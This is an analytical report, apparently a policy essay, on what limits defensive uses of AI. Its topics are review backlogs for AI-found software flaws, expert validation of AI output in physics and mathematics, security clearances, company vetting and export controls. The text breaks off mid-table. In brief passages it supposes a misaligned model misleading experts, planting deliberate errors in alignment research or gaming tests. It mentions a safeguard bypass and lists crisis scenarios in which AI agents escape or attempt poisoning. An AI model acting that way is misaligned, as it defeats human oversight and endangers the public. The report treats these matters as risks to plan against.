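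The curl team decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public from October 26, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that all the key maintainers were overloaded and added, "We aim to not drown." He accepted that the change would not reduce the work per report and would give attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws. The team could not simply ignore such flaws, because someone else could get them listed through the CVE system's appeals process.

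### Reports without prior review

Anthropic responded to its own shortage of reviewers by sending out more findings unreviewed. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it said it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends Claude's reports straight to projects that sign up. In an early test, security professionals checked 97 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

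Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on one of the most widely used encryption libraries. Arapov says Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, are as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify the flaw immediately. Such evidence shortens each review, so the same number of reviewers can check more reports.

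For curl, the service created a lot of work for a small gain in security. Its first email, on November 5, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which Claude had rated low and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but no security problem | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
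| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch proposed in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. Some of the other proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on November 18, and the team had not yet looked at 23 ordinary bugs that came in the same email.

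The 11% confirmed at curl and the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard measure different things. Anthropic's reviewers count a finding as valid if the bug is real, and by that standard 41 of the 45 curl reports, or 91%, would pass. The curl team counts only bugs that threaten users, and it had recently become stricter about minor cases. Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl, so the flaws left in it may also be unusually minor. Curl's standard is more useful to a defender who needs to know how much safer the software becomes, and judging whether a bug threatens users takes most of the review time.

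Anthropic says on its *OSS Scanner* page that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports. In October, few people would have counted curl among them. But Stenberg reasons that if the curl team had not asked for the scan, other people with capable AI models would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. A project that declines one service may therefore still receive nearly as many reports.

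In the first week of December, OSS Scanner sent curl another 25 findings, all rated low. The team put them aside until after its December 9 release, for which it already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce and 43 patches to adapt for older versions. The team got some relief because more people contributed code to curl in 2026 than in any earlier year, many with help from AI. But Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, says their contributions also take up more of his time, since a maintainer still reviews and approves every change.

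Other projects report similar pressure. Stenberg's list of those struggling with AI-found vulnerabilities includes the Linux kernel, Python, Django, Firefox, Wireshark and wolfSSL.

### Microsoft's smaller pilot

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub tried sending fewer reports. In a pilot of an AI system called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Each project received about 16 reports on average, compared with about seven for the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard, so the pilot did not necessarily reduce each project's workload, but it did move more of the checking to companies with paid staff.

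The main choice for anyone using AI to find software flaws is who will spend the hours needed to separate the serious ones from the trivial ones. If the company with the AI does it, its own queue grows, as Anthropic's did. If it passes the findings on, the queue moves to people who usually have less time and did not choose how many findings to receive.

### Companies that fix their own code

Companies have patched their own software much faster. Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, shortly before its May update. Within three weeks, customers had used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for Anthropic's open-source reports between May and November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their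 own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Across the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had patched fewer than one reported flaw per project on average by November. Firefox is also open source, so being open source does not by itself make fixing slow. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the program, and it decides what they work on and when to release their fixes.

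A company also has less work to do when it finds a flaw in its own product. It does not need to write a report to convince a stranger, agree on a deadline or find out whether an outside project has already fixed the flaw. AI findings can go straight into its engineers' everyday tools. Microsoft (2026) describes MDASH working this way, with checked findings appearing as alerts in GitHub's security software. Microsoft's Windows security team says the system lets it search at a scale and depth it could not manage before.

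These comparisons do not show how much each advantage contributes. Anthropic does not say how many companies account for the 2,100 patches, how serious the flaws were or how many hours the fixes took. Companies that sign up for a new security tool probably have staff ready to use it. By May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws in their own software, but Anthropic does not give the total fixed.

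Still, AI's ability to find flaws can't explain a gap this large, since the faster group was using the weaker model. The same amount of defensive AI labor can achieve very different results depending on who receives the findings. If the supply of that labor surged tomorrow, large software companies could probably use much more of it than volunteer projects could. But those companies also build their products on open-source components such as curl, so their own security depends partly on how many hours the volunteers have.

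## Domain experts and outputs that only specialists can judge

More hours of competent checking would shrink the backlogs at Anthropic and curl. Extra hours help much less in other defensive work, where the shortage is of specialist knowledge.

More hours from a capable generalist can relieve a shortage of review capacity, but not a shortage of domain experts. A trained engineer with a free week can usually settle whether a reported crash happens, so a defender with too many crash reports is short of review capacity. The same engineer could spend a month on a proposed antiviral drug and still not know whether it would be safe, so a defender with too many drug designs is short of domain experts.

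Who can judge an output depends on the deadline, because a generalist with enough years can become a specialist. Someone who needs five years of study to judge a vaccine design can help with a plan that starts in ten years, but not with one that starts next spring.

### A mistake that a generalist would miss

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One problem concerned a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. Two of the weaker agents took formulas from a published paper on a similar problem, but those formulas hold only in five dimensions. A generalist who compared the answers with the paper would have found that the formulas matched.

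One of that paper's authors needed about a day to solve the new problem. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other qualified experts would have needed several days without AI, and that few people knew both the physics and the numerical techniques. So specialists in neighboring fields can make up for some missing knowledge by spending more time, but people further from the field can't.

Expert time is also harder to pool than generalist time. Suppose 20 experts in 20 different specialties can each check five outputs a week, and AI produces 100 a week. If the outputs fall evenly across the specialties, the experts can check them all. If half fall in one specialty and the rest are spread evenly across the others, the expert in that specialty can check only 5 of its 50. The group then checks 55 of the 100, although the other 19 experts have time to spare.

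A team based mainly at Yale rechecked six published physics tests, matching reviewers to questions by subfield. It could review only 56 of the 70 problems in one test because it could not find enough experts in the required subfields (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*).

### From crashes to treaties

Defensive outputs differ in how quickly and how clearly the world shows whether they are right. The waits in this table are rough.

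| Output | What shows whether it is right | Wait | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible crash | Running the program | Minutes | A trained generalist |
| Physics calculation | Repeating the calculation | Days | A specialist in the subfield |
| Long mathematical proof | Reading every step | Weeks to years | A few specialists |
| Countermeasure design | Laboratory tests and trials | Months to years | Experts choose what to test, and trials decide |
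| Alignment result | Tests on current systems, which may not predict later ones | Unknown | Specialists, who may disagree |
| Treaty proposal | Whether countries sign it and keep to it | Years | Governments with conflicting interests |

The outputs that are quickest to judge can be checked automatically. OpenAI's *Research* page lists an AI pipeline that found, validated and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Each flaw could let someone with ordinary access to a computer gain greater control of it. An attack that works on a test machine shows that such a flaw is real, though rating its severity takes more knowledge.

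*PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI in theoretical physics, notes that an answer with the right number may still rest on an invalid argument.

Slow feedback can still be clear. A vaccine trial takes months but usually gives a usable answer, so experts mainly decide which designs to test. An alignment method or a treaty may never produce a result that settles whether it works, in which case people have to rely on expert opinion instead.

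### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, AI output already arrives faster than experts can absorb it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000.

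Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three. By October 10 another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. Seventeen out of 722 is a low number, but it includes only the manuscripts with errors found in four days.

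Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the collection came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

Even then, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and as of October 10 nobody had done so for OpenAI's proofs. This can be a small job. One of the manuscripts is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced, but the paper's formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

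More than half of the manuscripts still need human readers. If each took a specialist two weeks, 400 of them would take 800 weeks, or about 16 years of one person's working time. No one person could read them all, because the collection covers most areas of mathematics.

Some manuscripts also depend on others. A 62-page paper in the release is about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two new results from the same release, so an expert who finds no fault in the paper must still check those results or trust someone else to check them.

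A long proof can take many years to verify. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer-checked version did not appear until November 2026.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October 6 release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI took a different approach when it announced three more discoveries on October 26. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organize groups to understand the results. In November, Quanta Magazine mentioned one such group, made up of eminent physicists.

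OpenAI's list of withdrawals and repairs records the errors people have found but not which manuscripts they have read, so it can't show how much of the collection experts have understood. Slow expert review probably does little harm in pure mathematics. During an outbreak, however, every week a defender spent waiting for specialists to assess a countermeasure would do harm.

### When the expert is wrong

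The physicists who contributed problems to TheoPhysEval also supplied the answers. A world expert could typically solve each problem in about a day or less. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to get nearly 90% of the full set right.

The organizers gave Astra the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked it to find its mistakes. For all but one, it argued that the human solutions were wrong. The experts rechecked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them. Astra's answers matched the corrected ones, which brought its score to 49 out of 50.

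Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of the wrong solutions. He told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and that it returns comments on nearly all of them.

Ansari and colleagues found even more problems with human answers. They investigated 308 apparent errors by an OpenAI model on the six physics tests and found that the model was wrong in only 19 cases. In 95 cases, the grading system had rejected a correct answer. In the other 194, the question or its official answer was defective. Some defects were ambiguities rather than mistakes in physics. For example, one question asked for an energy without specifying a convention, and two reasonable conventions gave answers that differed by a factor of four.

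Published mathematics has errors too. When the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 mistakes in 47 papers, all minor and correctable.

These cases weaken the case for making an expert the final check. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of answers wrong and an expert independently gets 10% wrong. If the expert's answer always prevails when the two disagree, then for every 1,000 answers the expert will correct 18 of the AI's mistakes and replace 98 correct answers with wrong ones.

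Always trusting the AI would also be a problem, because defenders would first need experts to measure its error rate, and a misaligned system might try to mislead them. In TheoPhysEval, neither Astra nor the experts were assumed to be right. Astra identified specific errors, and the experts could check them by redoing the calculation. This worked because each problem had a definite answer. A virologist who disagrees with an AI system about a vaccine may have no calculation that would settle the question.

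The method can also miss human errors, because it reveals them only when the AI gives a different answer. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct.

Experts also choose which problems to work on. Chandra and colleagues find that current agents lack physicists' sense of what makes a problem interesting, and are poor at switching to an easier, equally useful question when they get stuck. Ansari and colleagues gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none.

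### Biosecurity and alignment research

Figures on how long validation takes or how often experts agree are hard to find for biosecurity and alignment research, and most of the available evidence is indirect.

In biology, AI can finish its share of the work long before anyone can test the result. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes how researchers used thousands of OpenAI agents to analyze existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The analysis suggested biological mechanisms that scientists still have to test.

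A medical countermeasure faces an even longer wait than that work in basic biology did. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but it didn't learn how well the vaccine protected people until a large trial reported results in November.

Experts can help choose what to test in such a trial, but they cannot replace it. Suppose AI proposes 10,000 drug designs, 1% of which would work, and laboratories have room to test 50. A random selection would include 0.5 working designs on average. If experts can pick out designs with a 10% chance of working, that average rises to five.

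How well experts could judge such outputs is uncertain. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which the research organization FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists, were probably wrong. Those were closed questions with supposedly known answers. Experts may disagree more about a new countermeasure, because nobody has the answer yet.

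Alignment specialists have a harder task, because their methods must eventually work on systems more capable than any they can test. A model that behaves well in today's tests may be aligned, or it may have learned which behavior scores well.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will evaluate models rather than AI-written alignment research, but checking that research would probably require many of the same people.

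OpenAI's rules for the assessors cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules are useful in a small field, where people qualified to judge a company's models may have worked there or hope to, but they also reduce the number of experts available at any one time.

Alignment experts may also have to look for the deliberate errors that Cotra worries about. A reviewer can estimate the rate of honest mistakes by checking a random sample, but that sample could easily miss a few deliberate errors in the most important places. The expert therefore has to understand the work well enough to know where an error would do the most damage.

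### Training the next experts

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI could shrink the future supply of experts. People build expertise by doing routine work, so companies that automate entry-level jobs also stop training the people who would later check the machines. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Both claims come from an economic model, not employment records.

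AI is already taking over some of the work physicists used to give beginners. Supervisors often assigned new graduate students problems like those in TheoPhysEval, because adapting a known result taught them the literature and the techniques. Chandra and colleagues now consider such problems suitable for beginners only as exercises, since an AI agent can supply the result. Kagan-Kans mentions a doctoral thesis in physics that took a year and 500 pages of hand calculations, the core of which Claude reproduced in 10 hours.

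This does not show that universities are training fewer or worse physicists. Students can still learn from a problem that a machine has solved, as they do from textbooks. But they lose the chance to publish an original result early in their careers, which may make it harder to get the next job.

Some experts have also written down what they know. TheoPhysEval's contributors wrote out unpublished problems and solutions, and Chandra and colleagues hope that AI developers will find the collection useful. Nothing suggests that the contributors lost work as a result. Written expertise may even help a defender, because knowledge that only a dozen people have is easy to lose.

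Catalini and colleagues also expect practice with AI simulations to reveal people's talents sooner and help them master a field faster. This should work best where feedback is quick, since a trainee can attempt hundreds of problems and learn at once which answers were right. A trainee virologist could also practice on simulated outbreaks, but the lessons would be only as accurate as the simulation. The defective questions that Ansari and colleagues found show that practice material could easily teach mistakes.

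The effect of lost training depends on when defenders need the experts. If a field of 200 experts loses 5% of them each year and stops training replacements today, it will have about 171 left after three years and about 120 after ten. If crunch time begins within a few years, defenders will depend mostly on people who are already experts. Decisions about junior jobs today would matter much more over the ten-year transition that Cotra would prefer.

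## Security-cleared and otherwise trusted staff

Some experts who could solve an urgent problem are not allowed to see it, because access depends on an institution's permission rather than on skill.

Suppose the AI system that protects the US power grid starts ignoring attacks, and intelligence agencies have classified evidence that a foreign government tampered with it. Officials cannot show this evidence to the world's best investigator of sabotaged AI systems because she has no security clearance. If her clearance takes eight months, she cannot start until then, even though she already has the skill. Meanwhile, hundreds of officials may have permission to read the evidence but not the skill to interpret it.

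Defenders need people who have both the right skills and a security clearance. If 200 people have the skills and 10% of them hold clearances, only 20 can start on the first day, no matter how many other people the government has cleared.

Three forms of trust affect defensive AI labor. Governments grant security clearances. AI companies vet outside defenders before giving them models that could also help attackers. The companies also decide which of their own employees can use unreleased models, handle a model's learned parameters, or change the systems that monitor it. A person with one of these permissions does not automatically get the others.

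Staff with insider access may be the fastest to redirect, because their company has already vetted them. In the month before it released its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### How the US grants a clearance

The US security clearance process has three stages. In initiation, the applicant fills in forms about their life and work. In investigation, investigators check records and interview the applicant, along with relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbors. In adjudication, officials weigh the results against guidelines on matters such as drug use and foreign contacts, and decide whether to grant the clearance.

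The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported its average times for defense contractors' staff in mid-2026:

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Adjudication takes more than half the time needed to grant a Top Secret clearance. Even if investigators finished instantly, the process would still take 146 days. Access to some intelligence requires a further review after that.

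The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* estimates that about 80% of workers going through government vetting can start work before it ends, after a preliminary decision based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. But that estimate comes from incomplete agency data and includes people whose jobs involve no classified information.

### Why older figures look better

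The same progress report says that DCSA cut its investigation time for Top Secret and similar cases from 157 days to 60. The 60-day figure covers only the fastest 90% of cases, while the 97-day figure in the table is an average of all cases, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a sudden slowdown.

A few very slow cases can produce a gap this large. If nine investigations take 60 days each and a tenth takes 430, the average is 60 days for the fastest nine and 97 for all ten. The two published figures cover somewhat different groups of applicants, so the actual slow cases may not be quite this slow. An AI researcher who has lived abroad and has many foreign colleagues could easily be one of the slow cases.

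Many older figures for clearance times are also inaccurate. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the fiscal year 2024 timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, a third of it by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that did not follow guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances. The method affected the recorded times of 95% of the clearances completed across the government.

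Much of what Congress and the public heard about clearance times from 2020 to 2024 was too optimistic because the figures left out slow cases. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward, so it is hard to say how much faster the process has become. The 243-day average includes the slow cases, which makes it more useful for planning than the older figures.

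### Experts the government cannot call on quickly

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) examines whether the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis. It describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years, including a hidden backdoor in the AI system defending the power grid and the theft of a model that can help design pathogens.

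The government has some of the necessary experts at its AI standards center, national laboratories and defense research agencies. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concludes that most such experts work elsewhere, especially at AI companies, which employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. Federally funded research centers such as MITRE and RAND are probably the easiest to call on because more of their staff already have clearances, but they have too few people to meet the need alone. Few people anywhere know both AI and a second field such as biosecurity.

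Only US citizens can get clearances, which rules out many candidates. Most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad, although some have become citizens. Drug use is another obstacle. Some agencies tolerate almost none, while others overlook use that ended several years ago.

Hiring is slow even before the clearance process begins. The institute identifies three relatively fast routes, each with a drawback:

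- Temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act exclude people from for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers.
- Expert and consultant appointments are open to company staff, but appointees may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but the government cannot share the cost with the person's employer.

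These routes usually take three to six months. If a Top Secret clearance then takes another eight, the expert can start after 11 to 14 months. In a 12-month crunch time, an agency that began recruiting on the first day would get at most one month of work from the expert. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that it is of little use.

People from AI companies often own shares in their employers, which creates conflicts of interest, and few would want to sell those shares for a few weeks of government service. Conflict-of-interest rules are looser for temporary "special government employees" and for contractors, but contractors cannot make decisions on the government's behalf, and agencies need their own experts to check contractors' work. AI companies may also refuse to lend staff during a crisis, when they need the same people themselves.

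Experts who already have clearances can face delays when they change agencies. The institute's interviewees described waits of weeks or months, while the Performance Accountability Council reports that transfers within the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, take up to two days. Both accounts could be right, because moving within one department is easier than moving between agencies with different standards.

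The institute relied on interviews and legal analysis, not records of emergency hiring. In a severe crisis, officials might waive rules that look rigid on paper. The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a partial test. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the White House set up a task force within days, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest banks. But weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

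### Staffing at the US agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main group for testing advanced AI, had slightly more than 20 staff when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published its study. The center is now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, it employs only US citizens, and none of its six teams was hiring.

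Money explains part of this. The Institute for Progress put the center's budget at about $15 million a year, compared with the $84 million the center would need to do everything the administration has asked of it. The institute estimates that a technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so $15 million would pay for about 43 specialists and no computing power. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the center's funding to $27 million.

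The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year, more than 50 times the center's current budget, to match the share of government spending that the United Kingdom devotes to its AI Security Institute. Matching that share is a demanding standard, since testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. But even the proposed $84 million would only roughly match what comparable organizations spend.

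In June 2026, Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reported that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director. An executive order that month nevertheless gave the agency new work, including helping local governments and infrastructure operators get AI tools for defense.

Outside these two agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) has one of the government's largest groups of technical cybersecurity staff, most of whose work is secret. If those people can move to AI problems, the government has more trusted experts than the published figures suggest. However, one person interviewed for the 2025 study said that the government's cyber agencies were acutely short of people who could manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity.

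### How AI companies vet outside defenders

AI companies have expanded access to their strongest security models much faster than governments usually grant clearances. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that about 150 organizations would join the original 50 or so. The new partners were based in over 15 countries, and many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems. Each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were also getting access.

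By October, individuals could apply too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reduces the safeguards on several Claude models, including recent versions of Mythos, for people who pass its checks. It has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
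| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with permission, to test them | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Similar tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

An open-source maintainer can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID and a description of their work. For Red Team Access, organizations must confirm that they run background checks and prove their experience, for example through professional certifications or published research. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. High demand has already pushed reviews for Red Team Access past the two-week target, so company vetting can also create a backlog.

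OpenAI started a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and favored clear criteria and automated identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the expansion with Anthropic's much smaller initial group.

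A company can decide whom to trust faster than a government can, partly because it can correct its mistakes. Anthropic generally keeps records of how people in its program use the models, and it can withdraw access from anyone who misuses them. A government cannot take back a secret that someone has already read, so it has more reason to investigate people before giving them access.

Companies can also reduce the number of people they need to trust. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains how Mythos 5 can scan customers' code and give them a list of flaws and suggested patches without letting them give the model instructions. That makes it much harder for a customer to ask for an attack. This approach eases the shortage of trusted people, but it adds to reviewers' work because a person must still approve every patch.

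These programs are mainly useful for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program leaves its biology safeguards in place, so joining doesn't help a vaccine researcher whose questions trigger them.

### The June 2026 export controls

A government can also abruptly end access that a company has granted. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

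The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to a company statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it also covered foreign employees of US companies and cyber defenders at international partners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order.

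As written, the order cut off defenders by nationality, but at first it cut off everyone, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and so disabled both models.

Nationality mattered more when access returned. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 access for its other partners, including the international ones. ENISA had reached an agreement for access to Mythos 5 only shortly before the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

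The ban's effect on defenders is hard to measure. Gadget Review's *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That 'Helps Attackers More Than Defenders'* describes an open letter in which 76 cybersecurity veterans argued that the ban weakened defenders while attackers still had similar tools. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon's researchers. This supports the letter's point about this bypass, but it does not show that attackers had anything as good as Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

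*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the US government had approved. Defenders who rely on such models now need both the company and the US government to trust them, and defenders outside the United States have the least influence over either decision.

### How much defensive work needs a clearance

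Most defensive work is probably unclassified, which would make clearances matter much less. Nobody needed a clearance to find, check or fix the flaws in wolfSSL and curl, and vaccine design and most alignment research do not require one either. The clearest exceptions in Cotra's plan are weapons systems and some work on critical infrastructure. Measured in hours, well over half of the work she proposes could probably go ahead without clearances.

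Crises are more likely to involve secrets. The table gives a rough estimate of whether the AI experts would need clearances in each of the 2025 study's seven scenarios. The institute did not make these estimates.

| Crisis | Would AI experts need clearances? |
|---|---|
| A company's model works out secrets about US spy satellites from public information | Yes, because the government would treat its answers as classified |
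| A classified military warning system raises false alarms | Yes |
| An AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test | Yes to examine the original, less often to hunt for copies |
| A foreign state activates a backdoor in the AI defending the power grid | Only for intelligence about the attacker |
| Hackers publish a stolen model that can help design pathogens | Mostly no |
| Attackers use an AI company's model to create a new pathogen | Mostly no |
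| A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to contaminate a reservoir | Mostly no |

Clearances would be essential in three of the seven crises and useful in a fourth. In the other three, most of the evidence would be in private companies' records. The institute still recommends clearing experts to a high level in advance, because nobody can predict which kind of crisis will come.

A small amount of secret information can also delay a lot of unclassified work. Suppose maintainers have 1,000 unpatched flaws, and an intelligence agency knows that a foreign government is exploiting three of them. If the agency cannot tell the maintainers, they may fix hundreds of harmless flaws first. For much defensive work, it may be enough to give clearances to a few people who understand the software. In this case, they could write a warning that names the three flaws without revealing how the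 agency learned of the attacks.

Unclassified work can require other forms of trust. Someone studying whether an unreleased model is aligned needs insider access at the laboratory, and someone testing a power company's defenses needs the company's permission.

### What vetting prevents

Staff are vetted because people with access sometimes do serious harm. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist working on anthrax vaccines, had sent them. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a biodefense expert with authorized access, and vetting failed to stop him.

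Vetting should be stricter when one attacker could do more damage. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a powerful hacking model and 10 of them plan to misuse it. A check that catches nine of the 10, but also rejects 5% of the honest applicants, turns away about 500 defenders, or about 55 for each attacker it stops. Rejecting that many defenders may be justified if an attacker could use the model to shut down hospitals, but not if the attacker could get an equally good model elsewhere.

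Vetting can also help defenders directly. When a company cannot tell who is using its model, it has to restrict everyone. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and its June fix blocked even more ordinary programming work. Defenders verified by Anthropic encounter fewer of these blocks.

Trusted people require continuing attention after they are approved. The US government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every several years, but now runs automated record checks on them continuously. These checks have revealed problems the government did not know about, and investigators must follow up on the serious ones. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, the number of such cases waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000. This increase and a surge in new applications helped push the total backlog at the Defense Counterintelligence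 and Security Agency (DCSA) from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000. ClearanceJobs reports that people with unresolved alerts may be unable to move to a new project, even while they continue to work in a trusted position.

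## The capacity of institutions to decide and act

Even an expert with the right skills and clearances usually cannot order anyone to act. That takes institutional decision capacity, which is different from review. Once a reviewer has judged an output correct, a decision-maker still has to accept the downsides of acting on it and tell people to go ahead.

Suppose AI finds a flaw in the software behind a hospital's patient monitors, and a reviewer confirms that a patch fixes it. Installing the patch requires switching the monitors off for an hour. The hospital could install it tonight, when the ward is full, or on Sunday, when it will be quieter but attackers will have had four more days to exploit the flaw. The reviewer's finding doesn't settle when to install the patch, so someone has to choose and answer for the decision if a patient is harmed.

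### The parts of a decision

A decision like this has five parts, and better analysis speeds up some of them much more than others.

| Part | In the hospital | What extra analysis can do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone learns that the flaw affects the monitors | A lot, because AI can compare new flaws with a list of the hospital's equipment |
| Assigning responsibility | The IT department, the ward or the manufacturer takes charge | Little, if each thinks the job belongs to another |
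| Consulting | Doctors and engineers raise objections | Some, because AI can set out the options, but people need time to respond |
| Authorizing | A manager accepts the risk | Little, once the facts are clear |
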